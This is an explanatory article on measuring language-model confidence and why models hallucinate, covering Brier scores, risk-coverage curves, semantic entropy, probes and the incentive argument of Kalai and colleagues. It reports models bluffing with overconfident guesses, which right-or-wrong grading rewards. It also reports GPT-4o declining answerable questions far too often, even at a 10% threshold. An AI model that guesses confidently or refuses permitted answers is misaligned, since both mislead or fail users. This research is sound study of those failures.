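The first term, calibration, is a squared version of ECE. The resolution term measures how far the groups' accuracies are from the overall accuracy, and it lowers the score. The base-rate term, *a*(1 − *a*), depends only on how often the model is right.

| System | Calibration | Resolution | Base rate | Brier score |
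|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, original confidence | 0.225 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.425 |
| Model A, rescaled confidence | 0 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Model B | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

For Model A, the calibration term is ½(0.3)² + ½(0.6)² = 0.225, and the resolution term is ½(0.2)² + ½(0.2)² = 0.04. Rescaling removes the calibration term without changing the resolution term.

The Brier score also has a direct link to the value of declining. Use the partial-credit version of the scoring, in which a right answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and a blank *t*. Suppose that users' thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and that the system answers whenever *q* is above the user's threshold. A correct answer then earns *q* + (1 − *q*²)/2 on average, and a wrong one (1 − *q*²)/2. Averaged over all questions, that comes to

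½(1 + accuracy − Brier score).

For this mix of users, lowering the Brier score by 0.01 is worth exactly as much as raising accuracy by one percentage point. Model B scores 0.625 and the rescaled Model A scores 0.60, although Model A scored higher at a threshold of 50%. Model B's extra correct answers are worth more to users with low thresholds, and an even spread of thresholds includes many of these users.

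Brier scores are hard to compare across tests because they mix a model's knowledge with its ability to judge that knowledge. Cacioli points out that even the three-part split doesn't fully separate the two. A model that is right 95% of the time and always reports 95% confidence has no discrimination, yet its Brier score of 0.0475 is far better than the rescaled Model A's. Brier scores still carry information that accuracy misses. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) had models spread probabilities over the options in multiple-choice questions, and found that ranking the models by Brier score changed their order more than rewording the ordinary test did.

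### The risk-coverage curve

A developer who has to choose a cutoff needs more detail than any single number gives. A *risk-coverage curve* shows the selective error (the share of the given answers that are wrong) at each level of coverage (the share of questions answered). To draw one, sort the answers by confidence and release them one at a time, starting with the most confident. Here are ten invented answers, six of them right:

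| Coverage | Confidence of the last answer released | Is it right? | Selective error | Total score at *L* = 1 | Total score at *L* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 98% | yes | 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 20% | 95% | yes | 0% | 2 | 2 |
| 30% | 91% | yes | 0% | 3 | 3 |
| 40% | 86% | no | 25% | 2 | 0 |
| 50% | 80% | yes | 20% | 3 | 1 |
| 60% | 72% | yes | 17% | 4 | 2 |
| 70% | 65% | no | 29% | 3 | −1 |
| 80% | 55% | yes | 25% | 4 | 0 |
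| 90% | 40% | no | 33% | 3 | −3 |
| 100% | 30% | no | 40% | 2 | −6 |

The curve starts at zero error, jumps at the fourth answer, dips, and climbs to 40% at the right end. With thousands of answers it would be much smoother. At *L* = 1, the cutoffs that release six and eight answers tie for best. At *L* = 3, the best cutoff releases only three, because the penalty for the confident mistake in fourth place is larger than the combined reward for the next two correct answers.

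Suppose the model learns to solve the last problem but its confidence in that answer stays at 30%. Accuracy rises from 60% to 70%, but the best score at *L* = 3 stays at 3 until the confidence also rises, because the system still withholds the answer.

In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), the Oxford research group OATML used a closely related measure, the rejection-accuracy curve, which shows how accuracy improves as the system refuses the questions it is least sure about. The group summarised each curve by the area under it. Yona and colleagues recommend publishing the whole curve, since ECE and AUROC can both look decent even when the system must refuse a very large share of questions to reach a low error rate.

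They show this with a simulated model that has good calibration, a 25% error rate and an AUROC of 0.71. Cutting its error rate to 5% means discarding 52% of its correct answers. At an AUROC of 0.85, the loss is still about 28%, and it falls below 5% only at 0.95 or more. Under the error penalty, giving up 39 correct answers per hundred questions to remove about 20 errors is worthwhile only if *L* is around 2 or higher. The exact losses depend on the simulated distribution, since different curves can have the same AUROC, but they show that even a well-calibrated model may have to discard many correct answers to avoid errors.

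### Does calibration error measure hallucination?

Kalai and colleagues argue that calibration error does not show how much a model hallucinates, though some tests report it as a sign of this. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, describes the calibration error it reports as loosely indicative of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues give two counterexamples. A model that answers every question wrongly with 0% confidence has a calibration error of 0, although all its answers are false. A model that answers every question correctly, also with 0% confidence, has a calibration error of 100% but never hallucinates.

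Kalai and colleagues argue that it may be better to withhold the always-wrong model's answers, because some users ignore warnings such as "0% confidence". This seems right for most chatbots, even if a falsehood with that label arguably isn't a hallucination because it isn't stated with confidence. Calibration error measures the numbers attached to answers, while hallucination depends on which answers reach the user and how the model words them.

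Calibration still matters despite these counterexamples. A filter that used the confidence scores would discard everything the always-wrong model wrote, which is the ideal result, but it would also discard everything the always-right model wrote, which is the worst possible one. Calibration error is therefore a warning sign for a system that uses confidence to decide when to decline, but it can't replace a count of the wrong answers the system actually gives.

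### The Distributional Correctness Score

*Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness* (Burns, 2025) proposes a score that includes "I don't know" among the options. Suppose two models each put 40% probability on the correct option of a multiple-choice question. One puts 59% on wrong options and 1% on "I don't know", while the other puts 21% on wrong options and 39% on "I don't know". Both get the same accuracy score, since the correct option is the most likely for each, but Burns considers the model that puts more probability on "I don't know" more trustworthy.

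With the weight for correct answers set to 1, the Distributional Correctness Score (DCS) is

(*C* − *L*·*W*)(1 − *I*),

where *C* is the probability on the correct option, *W* the total on wrong options and *I* the probability on "I don't know". At *L* = 1 the two models score −0.19 and +0.12. Full confidence in the right answer scores 1, full confidence in a wrong one −1, and a definite "I don't know" 0. A model that must either commit fully to one answer or decline should answer when its chance of being right is above the usual threshold, *t*.

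DCS is deliberately not a proper scoring rule. Suppose a model assigns 60% probability to option A and 40% to option B. At *L* = 1, reporting those probabilities scores 0.04 on average, while putting 100% on A scores 0.2. The best report is always 100% on the most likely option or 100% on "I don't know". A model that learned to maximise DCS would choose correctly between answering and declining at one penalty, but it would lose the graded confidence that users with other penalties need.

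A probability can describe what a forecaster knows, even about a settled fact. This is a reply to Burns, who argues that it makes no sense to ask a model for frequencies because a test question has a fixed answer. Dawid discusses forecasts of the height of the Eiffel Tower alongside forecasts of rain, and says that calibration doesn't require a "true" probability for either.

The evidence for DCS is also narrow. Burns tested six models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, using 12 multiple-choice tests, and all six averaged below 0 on half of the tests. Calculating the score requires a probability for each option on a list, and multiple-choice questions supply that list. Burns suggests extending the score to numerical answers, but tasks that ask for a proof or a program have no list of options.

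## Where a language model's confidence can be read, and how far to trust it

ECE, AUROC and the Brier score all require a confidence number, which a developer can get in several ways. Some methods need only the text of the model's replies, while others need access to the model's internal calculations. Two methods can give very different numbers for the same answer.

### Token probabilities

The method of measuring a model's confidence that needs the least computation is to read the probabilities it already computes for every possible next token. This works best on multiple-choice questions, where the answer is a single letter. If the model assigns "B" a probability of 80%, its confidence in that option is 80%.

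Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested the calibration of Anthropic models of four sizes. The largest were well calibrated on a wide range of questions, as long as the prompt listed the answer options with letters. Calibration improved with model size and when the prompt included a few solved examples. But replacing one option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration significantly worse.

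Confidence is harder to read from written answers. Multiplying the tokens' probabilities gives a figure that shrinks as the answer gets longer, so ten tokens at 90% each come to only 35%. Researchers often use the geometric mean instead, which is 90% here, although OATML notes that this has little theoretical justification. Probability is also split between wordings of the same answer, such as "Washington", "George Washington" and many longer replies when the question is who the first US president was, so a low probability for one wording isn't evidence that the model is uncertain about the answer.

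*Post-training*, the training that turns an autocomplete into a chatbot, usually makes token probabilities less reliable. In an early example from OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report, the model was well calibrated before post-training and less so afterwards. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) measured the same change in six open models on MMLU questions.

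| Model | Accuracy, before and after post-training | ECE, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 63% → 69% | 0.07 → 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 74% → 79% | 0.06 → 0.11 |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 68% → 73% | 0.04 → 0.24 |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 81% → 83% | 0.04 → 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 49% → 58% | 0.06 → 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 73% → 74% | 0.10 → 0.25 |

After post-training, every model solved more problems but was worse calibrated. Expected calibration error (ECE) rose by an average of 0.16. The chat format, which marks who wrote each message, accounts for only about 0.03 of that rise, and the training accounts for the rest.

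A developer can repair much of this damage by dividing the model's raw token scores by a constant, called the *temperature*, before converting them to probabilities. A temperature above 1 brings the probabilities closer together without changing which option is most likely. For example, if a model had put 97% on one option and 1% on each of three others, a temperature of 4.1 would change these to about 50% on the first and 17% on each of the others.

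Kadavath and colleagues found that a simple adjustment of this kind made models trained on human feedback fairly well calibrated again. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) compared successive training stages of four small open models. Training on preferences between responses raised overconfidence on multiple-choice questions by 9 percentage points but hardly changed accuracy. After Moon fitted a temperature to each stage, calibration error and AUROC were nearly the same before and after preference training. This suggests that preference training mostly exaggerated these models' confidence without making it less informative.

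### Asking the model whether its answer is true

Kadavath and colleagues also tried asking the model to judge its own answer. After the model writes an answer, it is given the question and the answer and must reply "True" or "False". *P(True)* is the probability it assigns to "True". This requires one extra call, which takes little compute because the reply is so short, and it judges every wording of an answer by the same True/False question.

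P(True), the probability a model gives when asked whether its own answer is true, worked reasonably well in 2022. Keeping only the answers with a P(True) above 50% raised accuracy on trivia, arithmetic and programming tasks. Calibration was good when the prompt included solved examples and worse without them. Showing the model several of its own alternative answers before asking about one of them also helped.

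The main weakness is that models rate their own answers too highly. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed the same answer either in the model's own turn or in the user's message, and asked the model how likely it was to be correct. P(True) averaged 16 percentage points higher when the answer appeared in the model's turn. The gap was 18 points when the model was asked for a percentage, and 27 when it was asked for a phrase such as "somewhat high". A developer can therefore reduce overconfidence by pasting the model's answer into a user message.

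Raw P(True) can still be a poor guide to when to decline. Moon had twelve versions of the small open models answer only when P(True) was above 75%, the threshold for *L* = 3. They lost about 40 points per 100 questions on average, so declining every question would have scored better. When Moon rescaled P(True) using graded answers from the same test, the models instead gained about 5 points per 100 questions.

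### Stated percentages

The simplest method is to ask the model to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. This uses only a few extra tokens and works with any chatbot, including those whose developers hide the token probabilities. But the rating is itself generated text, so it may not match the token probabilities.

Pawitan and Holmes (2024), in *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo 250 questions about logical fallacies. Both models reported a confidence of 100 every time, though they got only about two thirds right. On a set of questions about causes, GPT-4-turbo reported 95 or more for 78% of its answers, and these were no more accurate than the others. When asked for fair betting odds on the same questions, it never offered better than even odds. The researchers think models interpret the word "odds" in different ways, but the two sets of replies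 are hard to reconcile with a single stable confidence.

*Reasoning models*, which write out long working before they answer, have the same problem. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports that their stated confidences cluster on a few values that right and wrong answers share, even after training meant to improve calibration. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) suggests that this training struggles because a model that nearly always states 95% hardly ever produces 40%, so there are few chances to reward a low number where it fits. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that rewarding only correct answers doesn't help either, because the reward is the same whatever confidence the model states.

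Overconfidence is most obvious on hard questions. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports models' stated confidence on Humanity's Last Exam. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 89%, with an ECE of 0.50, and the reasoning version of Qwen3-Next averaged 94%, with an ECE of 0.82. Reasoning seemed to help DeepSeek-V3.2, whose ECE was 0.47 with it and 0.74 without it. None of the six models that Dai and Wang tested on easier questions had an average ECE above 0.17. All these models are about a year old, and newer ones may do better.

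### Agreement among samples

A developer can also estimate confidence by asking the model the same question several times and counting how often each answer comes up. If six out of ten samples agree, the confidence in that answer is 60%. This method needs neither the model's stated confidence nor access to token probabilities, but ten samples take ten times as much compute as one, which is a lot for a model that reasons at length about each problem.

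Agreement between samples is a misleading measure of confidence when the model is consistently wrong. A model that has learned a common misconception may repeat it in every sample, which would give the wrong answer a confidence of 100%.

Asking the model to think again isn't a good substitute for fresh samples. When Pawitan and Holmes asked models to reconsider their answers to the fallacy questions, GPT-4 changed 83% of its answers and GPT-4o only 18%, although the two were about equally accurate. How often a model changes its answer seems to depend heavily on the model, and even on the wording of the request.

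### Semantic entropy

Counting matching answers is easy when they are letters or numbers. With sentences, something has to decide which ones match. OATML's 2024 method, *semantic entropy*, has a language model sort the samples into groups by meaning. Two answers go in the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question. The method then measures how spread out the groups are:

SE = −Σ *p*(*g*) ln *p*(*g*),

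where *p*(*g*) is the share of the samples in group *g*. (A fuller version weights each sample by its token probability, but OATML found that simple counting performs about as well.)

Suppose a model gives these five answers when asked where a chemist was born: "Lyon", "She was born in Lyon", "Lyon, France", "Marseille" and "It was Grenoble". The first three share a meaning, so the groups hold 60%, 20% and 20% of the samples, and

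SE = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 0.95.

If all five answers had meant Lyon, the entropy would be 0. Treating each wording as a separate answer would give ln 5, or about 1.61, the maximum for five samples, and would make the model look completely unsure. If the last two answers had both been Marseille, Lyon would still have 60% of the samples, but the entropy would be 0.67, because entropy also depends on whether the other answers agree with each other.

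A developer has to use graded answers to convert an entropy of 0.95 into a probability before comparing it with the threshold *t*.

OATML tested the method on 30 combinations of models and question sets, with ten samples per question. The method's average AUROC was 0.79, compared with 0.70 for P(True) and 0.69 for entropy calculated without grouping. The models tested (LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral) are now old, and P(True) seemed to improve with model size, so the gap may be smaller today.

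The grouping can go wrong. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, one model answered "1998" in one sample and "1 October 1998" in two others. The year doesn't imply the full date, so the method put the two answers in separate groups and flagged a correct answer as unreliable.

Semantic entropy also can't catch consistent errors. OATML's researchers designed it to detect what they call *confabulations*, wrong answers that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next. For example, when asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes named the right protein variant and sometimes the wrong one.

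### Probes on internal activations

While a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers called *activations*. A *probe* is a simple formula, often a weighted sum, that predicts from these numbers whether an answer is right. Running a probe takes almost no compute, but building one requires access to the model's internals and a set of graded answers.

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, built a simple probe from 50 questions. They subtracted the average activations for wrong answers from the average for correct ones, then scored new answers by how far their activations pointed in the resulting direction. The probe's AUROC was 0.69, compared with 0.58 for token probabilities. It usually worked best on activations from about two thirds of the way through the model's layers.

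The probe worked on questions similar to the 50 examples but not on other types. In at least two of the models, the direction for science questions was nearly at right angles to the one for questions about common misconceptions. OATML's own probe also got worse when the test questions came from a different source than the training questions. Kadavath and colleagues (2022) had a milder version of this problem when they trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. After training on trivia, the predictions still helped to separate the mathematics and programming problems the models could solve from those they couldn't, but they were poorly calibrated.

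It is doubtful that a model's activations contain more information about correctness than its output uses, although Armstrong and colleagues conclude that they do. They tested models with at most 8 billion parameters, and their paper is also listed under the title *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, which suggests that they may have revised the conclusion. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues found no such advantage in a larger model, Gemma 3 27B, in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026). Their probe had an AUROC of 0.59 for correctness, compared with 0.62 for token probabilities.

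### Do models act on their confidence?

A developer can apply any of these signals from outside the model. Kumaran and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, designed their study to test whether the model itself uses its confidence when it decides to decline.

Researchers turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into multiple-choice questions with four options. GPT-4o first had to choose one, and got 63.7% right. The researchers recorded its token probabilities and corrected them by temperature scaling, with a temperature of 4.1. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option, to decline. GPT-4o got 30.0% right and 13.4% wrong, and declined the other 56.6%.

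GPT-4o's confidence in the first round predicted which questions it would decline in the second far better than the question's difficulty or topic did. It was equally likely to answer or decline at a confidence of about 77%, which is the threshold for an error penalty of about 3.3. The change from declining to answering was gradual, with ten more percentage points of confidence lowering the chance of declining by only about 12 points.

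GPT-4o used its confidence to decide when to decline, but not very efficiently. Compared with the first round, declining removed 63% of its errors and 53% of its correct answers, which is worthwhile only if *L* is above about 1.5. The researchers report an AUROC of 0.90 for its corrected token probabilities, so a program that discarded the least confident answers should have done much better. The prompt may be part of the reason, because it included a false warning that some questions might have no correct option.

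The researchers tested whether confidence causes the decision to answer or decline. They used Gemma 3 27B because they had no access to GPT-4o's activations. They calculated the average difference in activations between high-confidence and low-confidence answers, then added or subtracted it while the model worked on 500 other questions. The model declined 66.5% of the questions when they lowered its confidence as far as they could, and 7.0% when they raised it. They estimated that about two thirds of this effect came from changes in confidence and a quarter from a change in how the model used its confidence.

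This is good evidence, but the researchers' definition of confidence weakens it. They defined high confidence as a large gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of declining. The direction they added may therefore partly represent the choice to decline, which would make its effect on how often the model declined less surprising.

In a final experiment, the researchers told the models to decline whenever their confidence was below a stated threshold. GPT-4o declined more often as the threshold rose, but was far too cautious. When its confidence was 80% and the stated threshold was 46%, it was as likely to decline as to answer, although it should always have answered. Moon points out that it declined 47% of the questions even when the threshold was 10%. A blind guess on a question with four options has a 25% chance of being right, so the model should never have declined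 at that threshold.

Gemma rarely declined to answer at first, so the researchers tried 20 rewordings of the prompt and kept the one with the strongest effect at the highest threshold. Their results for Gemma therefore show what it can do with a favourable prompt.

Wang and colleagues found much less evidence that models act on their confidence. They told ten models how many points a wrong answer would lose, from 0 to 100, and let them answer or decline. The models declined nearly the same share of questions whatever the penalty. At penalties of 10 or more, answering improves the expected score only when confidence is above a threshold of at least 91%. GPT-5-nano's stated confidence on Humanity's Last Exam averaged 51%, yet it kept answering, and its decisions matched the threshold rule on only 19% of the questions. Telling models explicitly to use their confidence made almost no difference.

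When a program applied the rule to the stated confidences instead, all ten models scored better. GPT-5-mini's score, adjusted for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.54 to −0.09. But all ten still scored below 0, because their stated confidences were too high for the rule to catch enough errors.

Moon's experiments help explain the disagreement. The small open models declined 20% of questions on average when the prompt stated a threshold of 75%. Adding one line telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that line in place, though, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the figure by less than one percentage point. Moon also told the models the probability that their answer was correct, so they only had to compare it with the threshold. They averaged 0.04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following the rule exactly.

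These findings are compatible if confidence affects which questions a model declines, while the wording of the prompt mostly determines how many. The task also matters. Kumaran and colleagues gave GPT-4o a confidence threshold, whereas Wang and colleagues gave their models a penalty, which a model has to convert into a threshold before it can follow the rule. A high abstention rate is therefore weak evidence that a model is taking the penalty for an error into account.

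### The "can't answer" pathway

In 2025, Anthropic's interpretability researchers traced part of the mechanism Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to decline questions about people. They looked for *features*, which are patterns of activity inside the model that correspond to recognizable concepts. One group of features, which they labelled "can't answer", pushes the model toward replies such as "I apologize, but I cannot find…". These features switch on by default in conversations between a user and the assistant.

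The model's "can't answer" features are on by default, and it answers only when other features suppress them. When the model is asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, his name activates features for familiar people and known answers. These suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model replies "Basketball". The name Michael Batkin doesn't activate them, so the "can't answer" features stay on and the model declines to answer.

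To check this, the researchers switched on the "known answer" features during the Batkin question, and the model named an apparently random sport, such as chess. When they suppressed the same features during the Jordan question, its reply sometimes suggested uncertainty. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) had described similar signals for known and unknown names. Steering them could make a chatbot refuse questions about known people or invent details about unknown ones. That paper had found the signals using a model that had not yet been trained for chat, so chat training probably adapted an existing mechanism.

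A model can invent an answer when a name is familiar but the requested fact is not. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude 3.5 Haiku named a famous paper that he didn't write. His name had weakly activated the familiarity features, which partly suppressed the "can't answer" group, so the model gave a plausible title. When the researchers suppressed the familiarity features strongly enough, it declined instead. It also declined, without intervention, when asked about a less famous researcher.

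This signal depends on the subject of a question and not on the particular answer, so it is a limited guide to whether that answer is right. It is probably even less useful for a mathematics problem, where a model can recognize every term and still fail to find a solution.

The pathway is also only part of the explanation. Switching on the "unknown name" features alone did not make the model decline the Jordan question, and many of the interventions had to be much stronger than the model's normal activity to have a clear effect.

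## Why models guess: what training and grading reward

A chatbot can have an internal pathway for declining to answer and still guess. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since his birthday is in autumn.

Their explanation, which they published as a preprint in September 2025 and in *Nature* in April 2026, has three premises. The first, a theorem, is that training on text leads a model to produce falsehoods even if the text contains none. The second is that most tests reward guessing over declining, which they support with simple arithmetic and a survey. The third is that guessing survives later training because developers choose between models by their scores on those tests. This last premise is empirical, and the evidence for it is much thinner.

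Kalai, Nachum and Zhang wrote the preprint at OpenAI with Vempala, who is at Georgia Tech. Zhang has since moved to Isara Laboratories. OpenAI sells the kind of model they discuss, and any developer would find it convenient to attribute much of the problem to public tests. But their main example of a model that guesses badly, o4-mini, is OpenAI's own.

### Producing valid text and recognizing it

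The theorem links generating text to classifying a given text as valid or invalid. Generating only valid text is in a sense harder, because a model that does so has implicitly rejected every invalid alternative. Kalai and colleagues make this precise by turning any language model into a classifier.

Take all the plausible texts on some subject and divide them into a set *V* of valid texts and a set *E* of errors. The classifier labels a text "valid" if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of errors, and "invalid" otherwise. Now test the classifier on a mixture. Half of the examples come from the distribution behind the training text, which the theorem assumes to be free of errors, and half are errors picked at random from *E*. The theorem is

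generative error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |*V*|/|*E*| − δ.

The proof treats the classifier's two kinds of mistake separately. The classifier accepts an error only if the model gives that error a probability above 1/|*E*|. That error makes up 1/(2|*E*|) of the test mixture, so it adds at least twice as much to the generative error rate as to the misclassification rate.

Now suppose the classifier rejects valid texts that make up 30% of the training distribution, and so 15% of the test mixture. A model that matches its training data will put about 30% of its probability on texts below the cutoff. Very little of that can be on valid texts, because each of them has a probability of at most 1/|*E*|, for a total of at most |*V*|/|*E*|. Nearly all of the 30% must therefore be on errors, so the model's error rate is again about twice the 15% misclassification rate.

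The term |*V*|/|*E*| is small when there are many more wrong replies than valid ones. A question about a birthday has 364 wrong replies and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know". If almost every plausible reply were valid, there would be little to hallucinate and the bound would be trivial.

The other correction, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the gap between how often the model produces texts to which it assigns a probability above the cutoff and how often those texts occur in the training distribution.

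Suppose a model always names a date when asked for the birthday of someone its training text never mentions. It has no information about the date, so it gives each one a probability of 1/365, just below the cutoff of 1/364. The classifier therefore rejects every date, including the valid ones, which make up half the test, so its misclassification rate is 50%. Since δ is 0 here, the lower bound on the model's error rate is 100% − 2/364, or about 99.5%. The actual error rate is 364/365, or about 99.7%.

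Pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, tends to make δ small. It rewards the model for giving higher probability to the text it sees. If the model produced its high-probability texts too often or too rarely, multiplying all their probabilities by some constant would improve its predictions. Once training reaches an optimum, no such change can help, so δ is close to 0. This argument does not depend on predicting one word at a time or on a particular kind of neural network.

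### Facts that appear once

The theorem is more useful with an estimate of how many facts a model can't know. Kalai and colleagues base their estimate on the *singleton rate*, the share of training examples that state a fact found nowhere else in the data. The estimate builds on Alan Turing's method for estimating how much of a population a sample has missed.

Suppose a training set contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and 20 million of them are about people whose birthday appears only once. By Turing's estimate, about 20% of further statements from the same source would be about people whose birthdays are not in the data. A model that matches its training distribution will state birthdays for such people about that often, and nearly all of those birthdays will be wrong. Its expected hallucination rate on birthdays is therefore at least about 20%.

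Singletons matter because their number is a rough estimate of how many facts are missing from the training data. This doesn't imply that models get the singletons themselves wrong, since a model may have memorized every one of them.

Training can't depend on a birthday that the data never mention, so the proof by Kalai and colleagues treats the date as if someone picked it at random after training. No classifier can do better than a coin toss on such dates. Doubling the 50% misclassification rate then gives the full share of birthdays missing from the data.

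With *N* training examples, the full bound, which holds with at least 99% probability, is

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|*E*| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ.

For 100 million examples, the term with *N* is about 1.5 percentage points, and the bound is roughly 18%. For 10,000 examples, it is 90 points, so the theorem gives no useful bound. The bound is close to the best possible for large *N*, because a calibrated model that memorizes every stated birthday and guesses the others errs at about the singleton rate.

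Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested how the share of facts that appear only once in training (singletons) affects the share of false statements a model produces. They trained very simple models, which predict each item from the one before, on 10,000 statements about films, and varied the share of singletons. The share of false statements rose roughly linearly, from about 0% with no singletons to about 50% when every fact was a singleton. Miscalibration also rose, which is why the error rate could stay below the singleton rate.

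They also fine-tuned language models on invented biographies. Repeating 5% of the examples ten times late in training made T5-Small less calibrated and cut its hallucinations by about 40%. In two versions of GPT-2, hallucinations fell by only 8 to 10%, and only when the repetition came early. This supports the predicted trade-off between calibration and hallucination, although these models are old and tiny by current standards. The journal lists the reviewers as A.K. of OpenAI and S.S.V. of Georgia Tech, apparently Kalai and Vempala, so the check was not fully independent.

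Invented references are one of the best-known kinds of hallucination, and singletons (facts that appear only once in the training text) don't explain them. People publicize their books and papers, so most titles should appear many times. Yet when Kalai and colleagues asked ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama for the title of Kalai's dissertation, each gave a made-up title and the wrong year. The researchers suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

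The general theorem covers this case, because a poor model also misclassifies. The paper's clearest example is a model that predicts each word from the previous two. It can't determine whether "She lost it and was completely out of" should end with "her mind" or "his mind", because its only input is "out of". Bad training data, unfamiliar questions and problems that are too hard to compute can also cause errors. Because there are so many possible causes, the theory is better at classifying hallucinations after they occur than at predicting how many a given model will produce.

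### Why hallucination isn't inevitable

A program never hallucinates if it answers only from a question-and-answer database and a calculator, and otherwise replies "I don't know". Neither does a model that always replies "I don't know". These examples don't contradict the theorem, because both have a large δ. For example, if "I don't know" is the response to 10% of questions in the training text but the model gives it to every question, δ is 0.9 and the bound falls below 0.

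Adding more examples of "I don't know" to the training text wouldn't solve the problem. A calibrated pretrained model learns to decline about as often as the people who wrote the text did, but they declined because of gaps in their own knowledge, which are different from the model's gaps.

Kalai and colleagues conclude that a finished model should be "poorly calibrated" as measured by δ, which compares the text a model produces with its training text. This is a different measure from how closely the model's confidence in its answers matches how often they are correct. A chatbot that declines far more often than people do on the internet would have a large δ, but its stated percentages could still be accurate.

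The theorem is therefore about pretrained models, but most people only use models that have had further training. In his talk, Vempala said that this training could in principle bring hallucinations down to zero. The rest of the argument is about why it hasn't.

### Why guessing wins under right-or-wrong marking

Most tests of language models give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". Under that rule declining is never optimal, and the proof takes two lines:

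1. An answer's expected score is its probability of being correct, while declining scores 0.
2. At least one plausible answer must be correct, so at least one has a probability above 0, and giving it beats declining.

The proof holds even if the model is bad at judging its own answers. A random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so a model that guesses on 3,650 unknown birthdays will, on average, get 10 right and 3,640 wrong. An accuracy leaderboard ranks models by the share of questions they get right, so this model would rank above an otherwise identical one that left all 3,650 blank.

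To find out how common this marking is, Kalai and colleagues in June 2025 examined ten evaluations from four leaderboards: HELM Capabilities, the Open LLM Leaderboard, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam.

| Evaluation | How it marks a reply | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA, MMLU-Pro, MuSR | Multiple choice | None |
| BBH | Multiple choice or exact match | None |
| Omni-MATH, MATH (hardest level) | Equivalence to a reference answer | None |
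| Humanity's Last Exam | Multiple choice or equivalence | None |
| IFEval | Checks that the reply followed instructions | None |
| SWE-bench | Runs tests on a software patch | None |
| WildBench | A language model gives 1 to 10 points | Some |

Even WildBench may favour a guess. Its grading instructions give 3 or 4 points to a reply that doesn't meaningfully help the user, which would probably include "I don't know", and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with factual errors or hallucinations. Some of the other evaluations also use language models as graders, which sometimes accept long wrong answers, and this slightly increases the reward for bluffing.

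Ten evaluations are a small sample, and the researchers chose them for their influence. HELM as a whole contains hundreds, and a fraction of them allow "I don't know". One of these is BBQ, which has a question about a Christian and a Muslim fleeing the scene of a bombing. It asks who probably planted the bomb, and the correct option is that nobody can tell. The leaderboard that HELM shows first doesn't include these tests. The survey is also about a year and a half old, and the Open LLM Leaderboard stopped updating in 2025.

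### Do scores shape models?

The proof shows what a model should do to maximise its score. But a chatbot's behaviour comes from its training, and leaderboards don't train models. Kalai and colleagues concede on OpenAI's website that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". They claim that developers use scores to choose data, architectures and training methods, so a change that reduces guessing appears to make the model worse. For example, the filter that withholds inconsistent answers lowered the accuracy of all four models they tried it on.

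Their direct evidence for this is mostly that developers publish these scores. Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro included results on GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, and OpenAI has published results on many of the same tests. SimpleQA is stronger evidence because its graders record blank answers separately from wrong ones and its creators didn't intend accuracy to be the headline figure, yet developers often report it that way. This shows which numbers developers care about, but not how much guessing they would remove if they cared about different ones.

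An experiment on training provides better causal evidence. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) studied reinforcement finetuning, the stage in which a model practises on problems and earns rewards for its solutions. They tested models on mathematics problems they had made unanswerable, for instance by leaving out information. Standard reinforcement finetuning could cut the rate at which models refused these problems by more than 80%. Making 10% of the training problems unanswerable restored much of the appropriate refusal, with little loss of accuracy on solvable problems.

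This is close to the incentive argument's prediction that a model trained only on problems where an answer can earn reward will learn to answer everything. But the cause in this experiment was the developer's choice of training problems. A developer can change that choice without waiting for leaderboards to change, so public tests are at most part of the explanation.

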